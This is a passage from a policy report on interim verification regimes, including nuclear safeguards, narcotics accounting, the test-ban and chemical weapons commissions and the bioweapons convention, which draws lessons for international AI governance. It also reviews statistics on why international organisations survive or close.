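which is enough for two bombs. Closing the accounts monthly makes a sudden loss easier to see, because less material has passed through and the errors are smaller, but the operator may have to stop the plant for each count. The agency therefore backs up the accounts with seals and cameras, which can reveal that somebody has opened a container even when the scales cannot reveal a loss.

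Every figure in the equation comes from a declared plant, so the accounts can balance even if the state runs a second, undeclared plant on uranium it has never reported.

### Iraq and the Additional Protocol

Iraq joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1969 and accepted full safeguards in 1972. Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, and according to *INFCIRC 153 after 25 years* (1997), questions then arose about whether inspectors would have detected misuse of the reactor in time. Even so, the agency's legal powers stayed the same for another decade.

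After Iraq lost the Gulf War, inspectors with special powers from the Security Council found a large secret enrichment programme. The vehicles they chased in June 1991 were carrying parts of calutrons, machines that separate uranium isotopes with large magnets. Some of the secret work had taken place at Tuwaitha, a research centre near Baghdad that IAEA inspectors visited regularly. They had checked the declared fuel there and found it in order, but their routine inspection rights did not cover the other buildings where the undeclared work was done.

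The agency could already request a "special inspection" elsewhere, but it had never done so to look for an undeclared site, and it had little information to base a request on. In early 1992 its board confirmed this right and told states to report new plants as soon as they decided to build them. Member governments also began to supply intelligence. Dust samples soon indicated that North Korea had extracted plutonium more often than it admitted, and in February 1993 the agency demanded a special inspection of two waste sites. North Korea refused and the next month announced that it would leave the treaty. The inspectors never got into the two sites, despite strong evidence of undeclared activity and a clear legal right to investigate it.

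Agency staff then sorted the possible reforms into those that existing agreements allowed and those that required new legal authority. The board accepted the first group in 1995. It set up a negotiating body, Committee 24, for the second group, and in May 1997 it approved the result, the model Additional Protocol (INFCIRC/540). The approval came six years after the discoveries in Iraq and twenty-six years after INFCIRC/153.

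Under the protocol, a state must declare its uranium mines, its nuclear research even where no nuclear material is involved, its factories for centrifuge parts, and its exports of specialised equipment. Inspectors can ask to visit such places at a day's notice, or two hours' if they are already on a nuclear site. They can wipe dust from surfaces and have a laboratory check it for particles of enriched uranium, which are very hard to clean away. With the right to make such visits, inspectors in Iraq before the war could have entered the other buildings at Tuwaitha.

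Germany, Japan and other states with large civilian industries again worried about cost and commercial secrets, and they obtained rules for "managed access", which let an operator cover sensitive equipment as long as inspectors can still check what they came to check. The protocol is also voluntary. Forty-seven states with safeguards agreements, including Brazil and Egypt, had not brought a protocol into force by June 2025, according to the IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025).

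### Searching for undeclared activity

The agency's annual conclusions reflect the difference between the two tasks. If a state's accounts balance, the agency concludes that its *declared* nuclear material remained in peaceful use. It draws the broader conclusion, that *all* of the state's nuclear material remained in peaceful use, only if it has also looked for undeclared material and activities and found no sign of them. The European Union's statement to the agency's board, EEAS's *Board of Governors International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA)* (2026), notes that for 2025, the agency drew the broader conclusion for 75 states and was still evaluating 63 others that had a full agreement and a protocol.

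No inspector can search a whole country, so analysts begin with how the state might build a bomb. They list the possible routes, such as taking fuel from a declared reactor or building a secret enrichment plant, and estimate how long each would take. Experts from member states helped design a model secret plant with standard processing times, to make the estimates consistent across countries. The agency counts a route of up to two years as near term and one of five years or more as long term. It then focuses more on the short routes and those that use the most sensitive material. Staff do much of this work at headquarters, where they compare declarations with other information.

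*Safeguards Culture* (Bytchkov and Carlson, 2024) describes the older approach as planning around each facility instead of the state as a whole. In 2012 Russia and several other countries objected to the newer state-level approach, arguing that judging each state separately could let politics or hostile intelligence shape inspections, and the secretariat had to write a long explanation for its board. By mid-2025 the secretariat had applied a revised version of the method to 45 states. The expected number of visits stayed the same or fell for almost all of them, so better analysis did not require more inspectors.

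The IAEA made almost 3,000 verification visits in 2025 to more than 1,400 nuclear facilities and other locations in 190 states, or about two visits per location, according to a summary of its safeguards statement in El Balad's *الوكالة الذرية تكشف الحساب النووي للعالم*. The agency reported more than 1,300 locations for 2024. These totals include places such as universities that hold small amounts of material, so counts of reactors and nuclear plants alone are much lower. Inspectors spent over 14,000 days in the field in 2023, according to Nuclear Engineering International.

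The IAEA spent roughly €150 million a year from its regular budget on safeguards in the early 2020s. *The Agency's Programme and Budget 2026–2027* allows no growth in the overall regular budget, even for inflation, although the amount of nuclear material to check keeps rising.

Coverage is still uneven. The five recognised nuclear powers let the agency inspect only selected facilities. Iran has allowed almost no inspections since the American and Israeli attacks on its nuclear sites, as Süddeutsche Zeitung's *Iran gegen Wiederaufnahme von Inspektionen* reported. From the 1970s, states that said they held little or no nuclear material could sign a "small quantities protocol", which suspended most of their duties, including the first report on what they held. It also suspended the agency's right to inspect them, so it could not check whether the exemption was justified.

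Mayhew (2023) treats the correction of this protocol as a rare case of the secretariat acting before a crisis. The board approved a stricter text in 2005, but each state had to agree to the change. Saudi Arabia gave up its exemption only in the year to June 2025. El Balad counts eleven states that still had the old text at the end of 2025, and the agency can no longer draw any conclusion about them.

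### Counting the world's legal drugs

Narcotics regulators adopted a similar method earlier, with far less access. In the 1920s, pharmaceutical factories in Europe and elsewhere made much more morphine, heroin and cocaine than doctors needed, and traffickers bought the surplus. A convention signed in Geneva in 1925 created the Permanent Central Opium Board, a panel of eight experts who could not hold posts that made them dependent on their governments. The convention took effect in 1928 and required governments to report their imports and exports to the board every quarter, and their production, consumption and stocks every year. Exporters could ship drugs only if the importing government had issued a certificate.

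The board had no inspectors, but it could ask a government to explain its figures. If a country seemed to be accumulating too much, the board could recommend that others stop supplying it. The American delegation walked out of the 1925 conference because the convention did not limit opium growing, and the United States never joined the convention. It still sent the board its statistics, and an American, Herbert May, became a member of the board.

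The 1925 rules did not specify how much of a drug was too much. The main manufacturing countries tried to settle this by dividing the market among themselves, but other governments did not want to buy from a cartel. A 1931 convention instead required each country to estimate in advance how much of each drug it would need for medicine and science. A new Supervisory Body examined the estimates and wrote them for countries that sent none, including those outside the treaty, so a government could not avoid a limit by withholding its estimate.

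Suppose a country estimates that it will need 100 kg of morphine. Three exporters report sending it 60, 45 and 35 kg, or 140 kg in total. The country reports importing 95 kg and consuming 80 kg, with stocks of 20 kg at the start of the year and 15 kg at the end.

| Comparison | Calculation | Gap | Possible causes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exporters' returns and the importer's return | 140 − 95 | 45 kg | Forged certificates, theft in transit, late or mistaken entries |
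| Exporters' returns and the estimate | 140 − 100 | 40 kg | Orders beyond medical need, or a poor estimate |
| Expected stock and reported stock | (20 + 95 − 80) − 15 | 20 kg | Theft from warehouses or unrecorded sales |

The last line is the same calculation that nuclear inspectors would later use. The first is harder for one government to falsify, because the figures come from both ends of the same sale. Quarterly returns also gave the board a chance to act within the year. If the exporters had shipped 105 kg by the end of June, the board could have told them to stop before the remaining 35 kg left. Sales of AI chips could also be checked from both ends if manufacturers reported their sales and data centres separately reported their purchases.

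The accounts made it much harder to divert drugs from licensed factories. Traffickers turned first to new factories in Istanbul, then to suppliers in Bulgaria and China. Diplomatic pressure helped close the Turkish factories in 1933. But most of the world's heroin later came from laboratories that used unreported opium and filed no returns. Like the IAEA before 1991, the opium board had a good method for checking declared material but could do very little about undeclared material.

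Its powers did not grow steadily either. In 1953 governments signed a protocol that would have let the board ask for an inquiry in a country, with its consent, and impose an embargo in serious cases. The protocol took ten years to enter into force. By then governments had signed the Single Convention of 1961, which dropped the compulsory embargo but extended controls over the crops themselves and attracted far more members. The convention also merged the opium board and the Supervisory Body into the International Narcotics Control Board, which took over in 1968, forty-three years after the Geneva convention. A further protocol in 1972 required governments to include planned opium production in their estimates. The new board still could not inspect without consent and relied mainly on letters, agreed visits and publicity.

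### What made the powers grow

The IAEA took forty years to get from its statute to the Additional Protocol. Mayhew finds that much of this development was a reaction to outside events, but the early steps did not all follow safeguards failures. Those of the 1960s followed growth in the nuclear trade and a change in Soviet policy, and the 1971 system came from a treaty bargain. A visible failure mattered most in the 1990s, after it became clear in 1991 that inspectors had missed a weapons programme. Doubts after Osirak had changed little because nobody could show that inspectors had missed one. In the mid-2000s the United States persuaded the board to set up another committee to strengthen safeguards, but there had been no comparable shock, and the committee ended without agreed recommendations.

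The bodies' earlier work also helped them gain powers. When governments wanted more from the IAEA, it already had inspectors, laboratories and agreements to build on. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, expects a similar effect for AI, with the first institutions creating pressure to close their own loopholes. The small quantities protocol partly supports this. The secretariat noticed the loophole and pressed for its closure, but some states were still using it twenty years later.

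The failure of the Baruch Plan is weak evidence that starting weak is the better strategy. It is a single case from the start of the Cold War, and the Soviet Union might have rejected a modest inspection scheme in 1946 as well. The delay also did less harm with nuclear weapons than it might with AI. Iraq worked on its secret programme for about a decade and still had no bomb when the war interrupted it. A developer could finish the training run in the earlier example in ninety days.

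Accounting would also be harder to apply to AI. Plutonium and morphine still exist after they leave the factory, so an inspector who arrives late can weigh what is left. Inspectors could count chips in the same way, but not the calculations those chips have performed, because calculations leave no material behind.

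## Weak bodies that stayed weak: the nuclear test ban and biological weapons

In the 1990s governments created two preparatory commissions to set up permanent inspectorates before their treaties took effect. The chemical weapons commission started work in The Hague in February 1993 and handed over to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in May 1997. The commission for the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty was created in November 1996 and was still preparing for that treaty to take effect thirty years later. GATT remained provisional for even longer.

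### Sixty-five states or forty-four

The Chemical Weapons Convention opened for signature in January 1993. It would take effect 180 days after any 65 states had ratified it, but no sooner than two years after it opened for signature. Hungary became the 65th state to ratify in October 1996, and the convention entered into force on 29 April 1997. By then the commission had trained inspectors, bought equipment and drafted procedures, although it left a list of disputes for the OPCW to settle. Inspections began that June.

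The test-ban treaty cannot enter into force until 44 named states ratify it. CTBTO's *Background Document by the Provisional Technical Secretariat* (2025) explains the choice of states. All 44 took part in the 1996 session of the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva and had nuclear power or research reactors. Russia, China and Britain had pressed for such a rule because they did not want to give up testing while India, Pakistan and Israel remained free to test. India refused to accept a rule that named it and blocked consensus in Geneva, so the treaty's supporters took the text to the UN General Assembly, which adopted it that September.

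By late 2026, 188 states had signed the test ban treaty and 179 had ratified it, most recently Tonga. It still needed ratification from nine of the 44 states that must ratify it before it can enter into force. The Korea Times' *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (2026) reports that the United States, China, Egypt, Iran and Israel have signed but not ratified, that India, Pakistan and North Korea have done neither, and that Russia revoked its ratification in 2023. None of the 44 has ratified since Indonesia in 2012.

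Swapping the two treaties' entry-into-force rules gives a rough test of how much the rules matter. The test-ban treaty had almost 70 ratifications by the end of 2000, so under the chemical rule it would have been in force by mid-2001. The Chemical Weapons Convention has 193 members, according to TASS's *OPCW kicks off conference in The Hague*, but Egypt, Israel and North Korea, which are all on the list of 44, are not among them. Under the test-ban rule, the chemical commission would therefore still be waiting for its treaty to enter into force.

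The comparison is not quite fair, since some states may have ratified the test ban early only because they knew it would not bind them for years. But the entry-into-force rules also changed what a state could gain by holding out. Once Hungary had ratified the Chemical Weapons Convention, the United States faced a date after which other governments would run the OPCW without it and American chemical companies would lose some of their exports. The Senate approved the convention five days before that date. Russia, Pakistan and Iran joined before the end of the year.

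Under the 44-state rule, a hold-out loses nothing by waiting, and its ratification achieves little unless the others ratify too. If each of the nine had an 80% chance of ratifying within a decade, independently of the rest, the chance that all nine would do so is

0.8⁹ ≈ 13%

If each of the nine remaining states had an independent 50% chance of ratifying the test ban treaty, the chance that all nine would ratify it would be 0.2%. But their decisions are not independent. Pakistan watches India, and Russia watches the United States, so one ratification might lead to others, or every state might equally wait for another to go first.

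Politics still explains why these nine have stayed out. The United States had already decided to destroy its chemical weapons when it joined that convention, but it intended to keep its nuclear weapons. The Senate rejected the test ban in October 1999 by 51 votes to 48, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation. Opponents doubted that the United States could detect small tests elsewhere or keep its own weapons reliable without testing. Politics also produced the rule, since the nuclear powers wanted the treaty to take effect only if it also bound their rivals. With a simpler rule, a permanent organisation would almost certainly have existed by 2001, but its inspectors would have had no right to enter the United States or China unless those countries joined.

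### A monitoring network without a treaty in force

The treaty requires its monitoring system to be ready on the day the treaty takes effect. That gave the commission a reason to build the system and run it "provisionally", as it has done ever since. CTBTO's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) describes the system's status at the end of 2025.

| Type of station | What it detects | Planned | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|
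| Primary seismic | Waves through the ground, reported continuously | 50 | 45 |
| Auxiliary seismic | The same, supplied on request | 120 | 110 |
| Hydroacoustic | Sound in the oceans | 11 | 11 |
| Infrasound | Very low sound in the air | 60 | 54 |
| Radionuclide | Radioactive particles and, at some stations, gases | 80 | 73 |

The commission had certified 293 of 321 stations and 14 of 16 laboratories. In 2025 it employed 340 people and spent about $139 million, not far below what the IAEA spends on safeguards. Its budgets since 1997 total about $3.1 billion.

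Analysts can usually tell an underground explosion from an earthquake by its seismic waves. An explosion pushes outwards in all directions, while an earthquake comes from rock sliding along a fault, so the two produce different mixtures of deep and surface waves. To establish that an explosion was nuclear, they need radioactive traces, chiefly xenon that seeps out of the ground and drifts on the wind.

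The network registered all six of North Korea's tests between 2006 and 2017. The first had a yield of less than about 1,000 tonnes of TNT, and much of the network did not yet exist, but a station in northern Canada picked up xenon from it about two weeks later. The stations found no xenon after the 2009 test. After the 2013 test, a detector in Japan picked up xenon more than seven weeks later.

The commission sends its data and analyses to every signatory, including those that have not ratified the treaty, so a small country can check a claim by the United States or China against data that neither controls. The commission does not rule on whether an event was a nuclear test, because the treaty leaves that judgement to governments.

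States that have not ratified the treaty, or have revoked their ratification, still help to run this system. Russia completed the last of its 32 facilities in December 2023, weeks after revoking its ratification. Robert Floyd, the head of the commission, told the Russian newspaper Kommersant in November 2026 that Russia still operated them and sent their data to Vienna. China gained another certified station in 2025, and the United States has donated analysis software.

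Provisional status causes practical problems. Only 50 of the 89 host countries have signed agreements that exempt the commission's equipment from tax and customs duties, and 42 of those agreements are in force. Much of the equipment is also old, yet member states froze the budget for 2026 and 2027, with no increase for inflation.

A similar commission for AI would find it harder to begin this way, because the power signature that Kimpson and colleagues studied has to be measured on the data centre's own supply. Other countries can detect the shock from a nuclear explosion without the testing country's permission.

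### Inspections that nobody can request, and inspections that nobody does

Floyd said the network could detect an explosion equivalent to 500 tonnes of TNT or more anywhere in the world. That is half the yield its designers aimed to detect and a thirtieth of the Hiroshima bomb's. The treaty bans all nuclear explosions, however small, and he conceded that the sensors would never detect explosions all the way down to zero yield.

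Inspectors are supposed to close that gap. They could search up to 1,000 square kilometres for aftershocks, disturbed ground and argon-37, a radioactive gas that forms when neutrons hit calcium in the rock. Half of the argon-37 decays every 35 days, so they would have to arrive quickly. But no state can request an inspection until the treaty is in force. When the United States accused China of testing in secret, which China denies, the commission could offer its sensor data but could not send inspectors.

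The nuclear test ban body can only rehearse inspections. In November 2026 about 250 experts, including Russians, took 150 tonnes of equipment to Namibia to investigate an imaginary nuclear test. Africanews' *La Namibie accueille un exercice international contre les essais nucléaires* (2026) notes that this was the third such exercise in thirty years, after Kazakhstan in 2008 and Jordan in 2014.

The OPCW has had the corresponding power since 1997. Any member state can demand a challenge inspection of any site in another, and the inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the 41-member executive council vote within twelve hours to stop it, so 11 council members can let it proceed by withholding their votes. A test-ban inspection would go ahead only if 30 members of a 51-member council voted for it.

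No government is known to have requested a challenge inspection. A government that requested one would have to reveal some of its intelligence, and if inspectors found nothing, the suspected state could claim that they had cleared it. Andersson Sundén and colleagues also cite the protection that powerful allies give. Britain accuses Russia of still using chemical weapons, according to the Ministry of Defence's *International experts convene in London to tackle evolving chemical weapons threats*, but has not requested a challenge inspection. After the chemical attacks in Syria, the OPCW's director-general instead set up a fact-finding mission in 2014, and in 2018 the members voted to let the organisation identify those responsible.

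The OPCW's great advantage has been its routine inspections, which do not require one government to accuse another. By July 2023 it had used them to verify the destruction of all the chemical weapons its members had declared, more than 72,000 tonnes. The test-ban treaty provides for no routine inspections. If it entered into force, it would create a legal ban and a right to request inspections, but experience under the chemical weapons treaty suggests that governments might seldom use that right.

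### Biological weapons: no inspectorate to build on

The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, bans an entire class of weapons but has no inspectorate, provisional or permanent. It has 189 members (Prior 2026, *With 189 Nations Bound By A Bio-Weapons Ban*). A member that suspects another can complain to the UN Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto action. The Soviet Union, one of the convention's three depositaries, ran a very large secret biological weapons programme for most of the treaty's first two decades.

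Revelations about that programme and Iraq's helped persuade governments to negotiate a protocol with inspections. The talks began in 1995, and by spring 2001 their chairman, Tibor Tóth, a Hungarian diplomat who later headed the test-ban commission, had produced a full draft. It would have created a permanent organisation, compulsory declarations, visits to declared laboratories and investigations of suspected breaches. The United States rejected the draft in July 2001, arguing that inspectors would not catch cheats but might expose defence work and commercial secrets, and the talks collapsed.

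American officials had reason to doubt that the protocol would detect violations. A weapons laboratory can be small, much of its equipment can also make vaccines, and a state can destroy its stock and grow more from a vial. Iraq hid its biological programme for four years from inspectors with far greater powers than the protocol offered. The protocol's supporters thought that declarations and visits would make cheating riskier and give governments a way to pursue doubts, but they had not claimed that the protocol would catch every violation.

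In 2006 the members agreed on a much smaller step, a three-person Implementation Support Unit. It organises meetings, helps governments write national laws and collects the annual declarations that members have promised to make. Many members never send theirs, and the unit cannot check the ones it receives. Members must renew the unit's mandate at each five-yearly review conference, so a single government could end it by withholding consent.

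The members returned to verification in 2022, when they set up a working group to strengthen the convention. The group covers seven subjects, from compliance to foreign assistance, and decides by consensus. Its chairman drafted a report that would create two mechanisms, one for scientific advice and one for international cooperation. According to CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026), most delegations supported the general direction, but Iran and Russia had raised objections. On the first day of the August 2026 session, delegations refused to confirm several paragraphs that they had accepted in informal talks. The United States questioned references to "legally-binding" verification and later objected to taking money from donors outside the convention.

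By the end of that session delegations had provisionally agreed 93.5% of the text, but that agreement lapses if they cannot agree on the whole. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) reports deep disagreement over export controls, which some members regard as a safeguard and others as a barrier to peaceful science. The passages on verification mostly list possible topics for future discussion, so even agreement on the whole text would not create an inspectorate.

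The group's final session was due on 7–11 December 2026, before a review conference in 2027. At the end of November, the group had still not agreed on a report. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian diplomat who presided over the 2022 conference, had warned in August that without agreement "the whole process risks imploding" (CBW Events, *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections*, 2026).

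Russia's position shows how demanding a stronger regime can also obstruct a modest one. In September 2026 its foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, called for a legally binding protocol with effective verification, Interfax reported. Russia may well want such a protocol, but as long as the United States is unlikely to accept it, Russia can ask for it without giving anything up, and the demand gives Russia a reason to oppose smaller steps.

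### Has the test-ban commission delayed its own treaty?

One view is that the test-ban commission makes ratification less urgent. The United States and China receive its data and help decide its budget without accepting the full legal ban or the risk of inspection. American policy gives this view some support. In its 2018 nuclear policy, the first Trump administration said it would not seek ratification, as Kommersant notes, but promised in the same passage to keep supporting the sensors and the data centre. For some years after 2001, the United States refused to pay for the commission's work on inspections while continuing to fund the rest.

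The opposite view is that the commission helps sustain the ban even though the treaty is not yet in force. States carried out more than 2,000 nuclear tests before 1996 and fewer than a dozen afterwards. A government that refrains from testing has less reason to worry about rivals if it can detect their larger tests. The commission cannot account for the whole decline, because the Soviet Union, the United States and Britain had all stopped testing by the end of 1992. It also cannot prevent testing on its own, and in late 2025 both the United States and Russia threatened to resume.

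Reluctance to accept a binding ban would by itself produce slow ratification and a commission without inspectors, so the commission's long life does not show that it caused the delay. Good evidence that it did would be a cabinet paper or parliamentary debate in which a hold-out state declined to ratify because it already had the monitoring it wanted. The 2018 policy comes close, but it shows only that the United States wanted the data and not the treaty, not that losing the data would have changed its mind about the treaty.

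In public, governments give reasons other than satisfaction with the monitoring network. Russia cited the American failure to ratify. Iran told the commission in November 2026 that American and Israeli attacks on its nuclear sites could delay the treaty further, according to ABNA's *Diamnya lembaga-lembaga internasional tentang agresi terhadap Iran mempertanyakan kredibilitas mereka* (2026). Such statements can be pretexts, but the timing is consistent with them. The US Senate voted against ratification in 1999, when the network had barely begun, so satisfaction with its data cannot explain that vote. The network has since improved, which has weakened one of the senators' objections.

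Ratifications did slow as the network grew. Of the 44 states, 31 had ratified by the end of 2001, five more had by 2012, and none has since. The first view would explain this, but it would also happen if the willing states ratified first. States outside the commission provide better evidence. India, Pakistan and North Korea have never signed the treaty and have no right to the commission's data, so the commission has not given them a substitute for the treaty. Yet they are no closer to ratifying than the signatories that are still holding out.

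After 2001 there was no provisional inspectorate for biological weapons to make governments complacent, yet a quarter of a century later there was still no permanent one. The comparison with the nuclear test ban is loose, because laboratories are harder to monitor than explosions, but it counts against the idea that governments would have agreed on something stronger without the weak body.

A direct test would be to withhold the data from signatories that have not ratified. The commission has never done this, and it would be risky, since those countries could respond by switching off their stations.

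## What decides whether an interim regime is replaced, strengthened or left in place

Evidence on why weak regimes are replaced, strengthened or left in place has to come from comparing past cases, because governments are unlikely to run experiments such as cutting off the test-ban data to see which states then ratify. Scholars have offered four main explanations: the power and interests of the leading states, the design of the agreement, the tendency of an established body to reinforce itself, and shocks that expose a failure.

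### Four explanations

Realists, who explain world politics mainly by the power of states, hold that governments create and keep international bodies only while this suits the strongest of them. On this view, a weak regime gains powers when the leading states want it to and closes when they lose interest. *Death of international organizations* (Eilstrup-Sangiovanni, 2018) explains that realists allow for some delay, because renegotiation takes effort and governments do not constantly review their interests. The Allies withdrew their inspectors from Germany despite what those inspectors had found, which is good evidence for the realist view. However, an organisation does not always close when a powerful state leaves. *When is Withdrawal from International Organizations Deadly?* finds that closure becomes more likely as a larger share of members leaves, but that losing a dominant regional power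 is associated with survival. Many of these powers later return, often after reforms.

A second explanation is that governments with similar interests can reach different results because their agreements have different rules. The best evidence is the contrast between the chemical weapons and test-ban commissions, whose treaties had very different entry-into-force rules. But governments write such rules to protect interests they already have, so some of a rule's apparent effect is due to those interests.

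Self-reinforcement makes an international body harder to replace over time. Setting one up is expensive, and closing it does not recover the money. As its staff become more expert and governments adapt their own procedures to its rules, a replacement has to be much better to justify the change. Staff also defend their organisation. When the United States announced in 2018 that it would stop funding the UN agency for Palestinian refugees, the agency's officials persuaded other governments to pledge more, and it kept operating (Debre and Dijkstra, 2020, *Institutional design for a post-liberal order*). GATT's long life also fits this explanation. However, self-reinforcement can preserve a weak body as easily as a strong one.

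Shocks can break such habits. The discovery of Iraq's secret enrichment programme in 1991 led to the Additional Protocol, after twenty years in which the IAEA's legal powers had hardly changed. Shocks can also destroy organisations. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni's later study, *What Kills International Organizations?*, ranks outside shocks among the leading causes of closure since 1815. In her earlier figures, 29% of existing organisations closed in the 1940s and only 5% in the 1980s. But a world war is a very different shock from the discovery of a secret programme, so evidence that wars close organisations does not show that exposed failures strengthen them.

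### Four ways in which rules change

James Mahoney and Kathleen Thelen (2010), in *A Theory of Gradual Institutional Change*, distinguish four forms of change. Displacement replaces old rules with new ones, as when the Coal and Steel Community took over from the Ruhr Authority. Layering adds new rules to old ones that stay in force, as the Additional Protocol did to the safeguards agreements of the 1970s. In drift, the rules stay the same but changing circumstances alter their effect. For example, the opium board went on checking the accounts of licensed factories while heroin production moved to laboratories that filed no returns. Conversion puts an existing body or rule to a new use, as when the commission meant to prepare for the International Trade Organization ended up staffing GATT.

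Mahoney and Thelen relate these forms to how easily opponents can block a change and how much freedom people have in interpreting or enforcing the rules. If opponents can block change, Mahoney and Thelen expect layering where the rules leave little freedom and drift where they leave a lot. If opponents cannot block change, the expected form is displacement where the rules leave little freedom and conversion where they leave a lot.

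The Additional Protocol fits this scheme. Nobody could force a state to give up its existing terms, so reformers wrote a supplement that each state could accept or refuse. The Ruhr Authority fits less well. Britain and the United States could have blocked its closure but chose not to, which suggests that the number of vetoes matters less than whether anyone wants to use them. Capoccia raises a broader objection in *When do institutions “bite”?* He says theories of gradual change offer a useful vocabulary for how people renegotiate rules over long periods, but are less developed in explaining the effects of institutions themselves, including on their own reform.

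### What the survival statistics show

Eilstrup-Sangiovanni traced 561 intergovernmental organisations founded between 1815 and 2005. By 2015, 218 of them (39%) had ceased to exist, at an average age of 23 years. Successors replaced 61, members dissolved 58, 48 fell into disuse, and 40 merged with or joined other organisations. Only four ended because their treaties expired, among them the Coal and Steel Community in 2002. That small number does not show that expiry dates are harmless, because the rate of closure depends on how many organisations had one.

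She then used a proportional hazards model, which estimates how each feature of an organisation changes its risk of closing at a given age. Organisations with worldwide membership had a lower risk than regional ones. Leaving aside mergers and successions, her estimates imply that a security organisation had about 1.8 times the risk of an economic one, and a technical or scientific organisation about half the risk of an economic one. Similarly, both of the security organisations that existed in 1914 closed during the First World War or in the decade after it, but only two of the nineteen technical ones did.

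These categories do not fit a monitoring body well, because it does technical work on a security problem. The estimated risk for a security organisation is almost four times that for a technical one, so the forecast would depend largely on which category is used.

The risk of closing also fell with age, levelling off at about fifty years, which is consistent with self-reinforcement. But the same pattern can appear even if no organisation becomes less likely to close as it ages. Suppose half of a group of new organisations are fragile, with a 50% chance of closing each decade, and half are sturdy, with a 5% chance. About 28% close in the first decade, 21% of the survivors in the second and 15% in the third. The rate falls only because fragile organisations make up a shrinking share of the survivors.

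Debre and Dijkstra used the same kind of model on a sample of 150 organisations from 1815 to 2014, chosen to represent different regions and subjects and supplemented with a few prominent ones. By 2014, 89 were still operating, 36 had died, 16 had successors and nine had become part of other organisations. Over the whole period, organisations with more than 50 permanent staff had just under a quarter of the risk of death that smaller ones had. After 1945, they had about a ninth. Successors were more likely to replace organisations that had weak formal institutions or whose members voted less alike at the UN. Clauses on withdrawal and amendment, including sunset clauses, had no detectable effect.

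The staff result may be exaggerated. Debre and Dijkstra had exact staff numbers for only 100 organisations, and most of those with missing numbers had failed. They recorded an organisation as small if the historical literature gave no sign of a sizeable staff, so some may look small only because they closed long ago and left few records. They also acknowledge that major powers may invest more in the organisations they most want to keep. The result on flexibility is uncertain too, because most of the treaties had similar withdrawal and amendment clauses. The study also counted sunset clauses together with amendment procedures, which would make a separate effect of expiry dates hard to detect. Their full model of replacement estimates about a dozen effects from at most sixteen replacements, far fewer replacements than statisticians would normally want.

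An organisation can also survive without achieving much. Gray (2018), in *Life, Death, or Zombie?*, examined seventy economic organisations between 1948 and 2013. She classed an organisation as alive if it was active and its members traded with each other at least as much as a standard model predicted from the size of their economies, their distance apart and their shared history. If it was active but trade fell short, she called it a "zombie". About 52% were alive, nearly 38% zombies and about 10% dead. Gray attributes the differences to the quality and independence of the staff. The Caribbean trade organisation CARICOM, for instance, struggled to fill senior posts as conditions worsened in Georgetown, Guyana, where it had its headquarters.

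An inactive organisation can become active again. Gray (2026) points out in *Operationalizing Institutional Vitality* that a dormant organisation can preserve its legal authority and institutional memory at low cost. The Organisation for European Economic Co-operation, founded in 1948 to coordinate the Marshall Plan, lost its main purpose when the aid wound down in the 1950s. Its members kept meeting, and in 1961 they turned it into the OECD, which took on economic data, country reviews and development assistance. Gray also distinguishes weak demand from weak capacity, because more staff cannot help an organisation whose members refuse to authorise action.

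These studies are a limited guide to what happens to monitoring bodies. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni left out agreements between two states, bodies created by other organisations and bodies meant to be temporary, so her data exclude SALT I, the Iraq inspectorates and the panel on North Korea. Leaving out bodies created by other organisations may make monitoring bodies look less likely to close than they are, since she cites an earlier finding that such bodies close at a significantly higher rate. Gray's study covers no security organisations.

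A regime can survive and still be weak. The support unit for the Biological Weapons Convention counts as a survivor on any reasonable measure, but it has only three staff. A replacement is not necessarily stronger either. UNMOVIC, which replaced UNSCOM in Iraq, had less access at first. Studies also classify the same event differently. Debre and Dijkstra count GATT as replaced, but under the definitions used here it was strengthened in place.

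### Thirteen cases compared

Seven of the cases below were interim in the strict sense: GATT, the Ruhr Authority, Intelsat, SALT I, the chemical weapons and test-ban commissions, and the interim Iran deal. Intelsat monitored nobody, so its entry in the column on gains refers to its members.

| Case and starting year | Outcome | Time taken | What the monitored party stood to gain | Default rule | Who could block change or renewal | Shock | The body's own capacity |
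|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allied inspectors in Germany, 1919 | Lapse | Nearly 8 years | Little from cooperation except an end to inspection | Continue until the Allies were satisfied | Any Allied power from 1923 | Arms revelations, 1926 | About 1,400 people |
| Opium board, 1925 | Strengthened in place, with setbacks | 43 years | Access to legal drugs | Continue | Each state, for itself | None decisive | Eight experts, no inspectors |
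| GATT, 1948 | Strengthened in place | 47 years | Access to markets | Continue | US Congress, over the trade organisation | None decisive | Permanent staff |
| Ruhr Authority, 1949 | Replacement | Under 4 years | Equal standing | Continue | The occupying powers | None decisive | Small |
| IAEA safeguards, 1957 | Strengthened in place | 40 years | Nuclear supplies and trade | Continue | Each state, for itself | Iraq, 1991 | Inspectors and laboratories |
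| Intelsat, 1964 | Strengthened in place | About 9 years | A larger share of control | Continue | Over a third of delegations in 1971 | None decisive | Working satellites |
| SALT I, 1972 | Lapse on paper; both sides kept the limits | 19 years to START I | Limits on a rival | End | Either side | New Soviet policy, 1980s | No separate body |
| Iraq inspectorates, 1991 | Lapse | 16 years | An end to sanctions | Continue until the Council decided | Five permanent members | Invasion, 2003 | Large, partly borrowed |
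| Chemical weapons commission, 1993 | Replacement | 4 years | Trade and a say in the new body | Continue until 65 states ratified | No single state | None decisive | Trained inspectors |
| Test-ban commission, 1996 | Persistence | 30 years so far | Limits on rivals | Continue | Any of 44 states | North Korean tests, 2006–17 | 340 staff and a global network |
| Biological weapons support unit, 2006 | Persistence | 20 years so far | Little | End unless renewed | Any member | Soviet and Iraqi revelations, before it opened | Three staff |
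| North Korea panel, 2009 | Lapse | 15 years | Nothing | End unless renewed | Five permanent members | Arms shipments to Russia | A small group of experts |
| Interim Iran deal, 2013 | Replacement | About 2 years | Relief from sanctions | End unless renewed | Any party | None decisive | IAEA inspectors |

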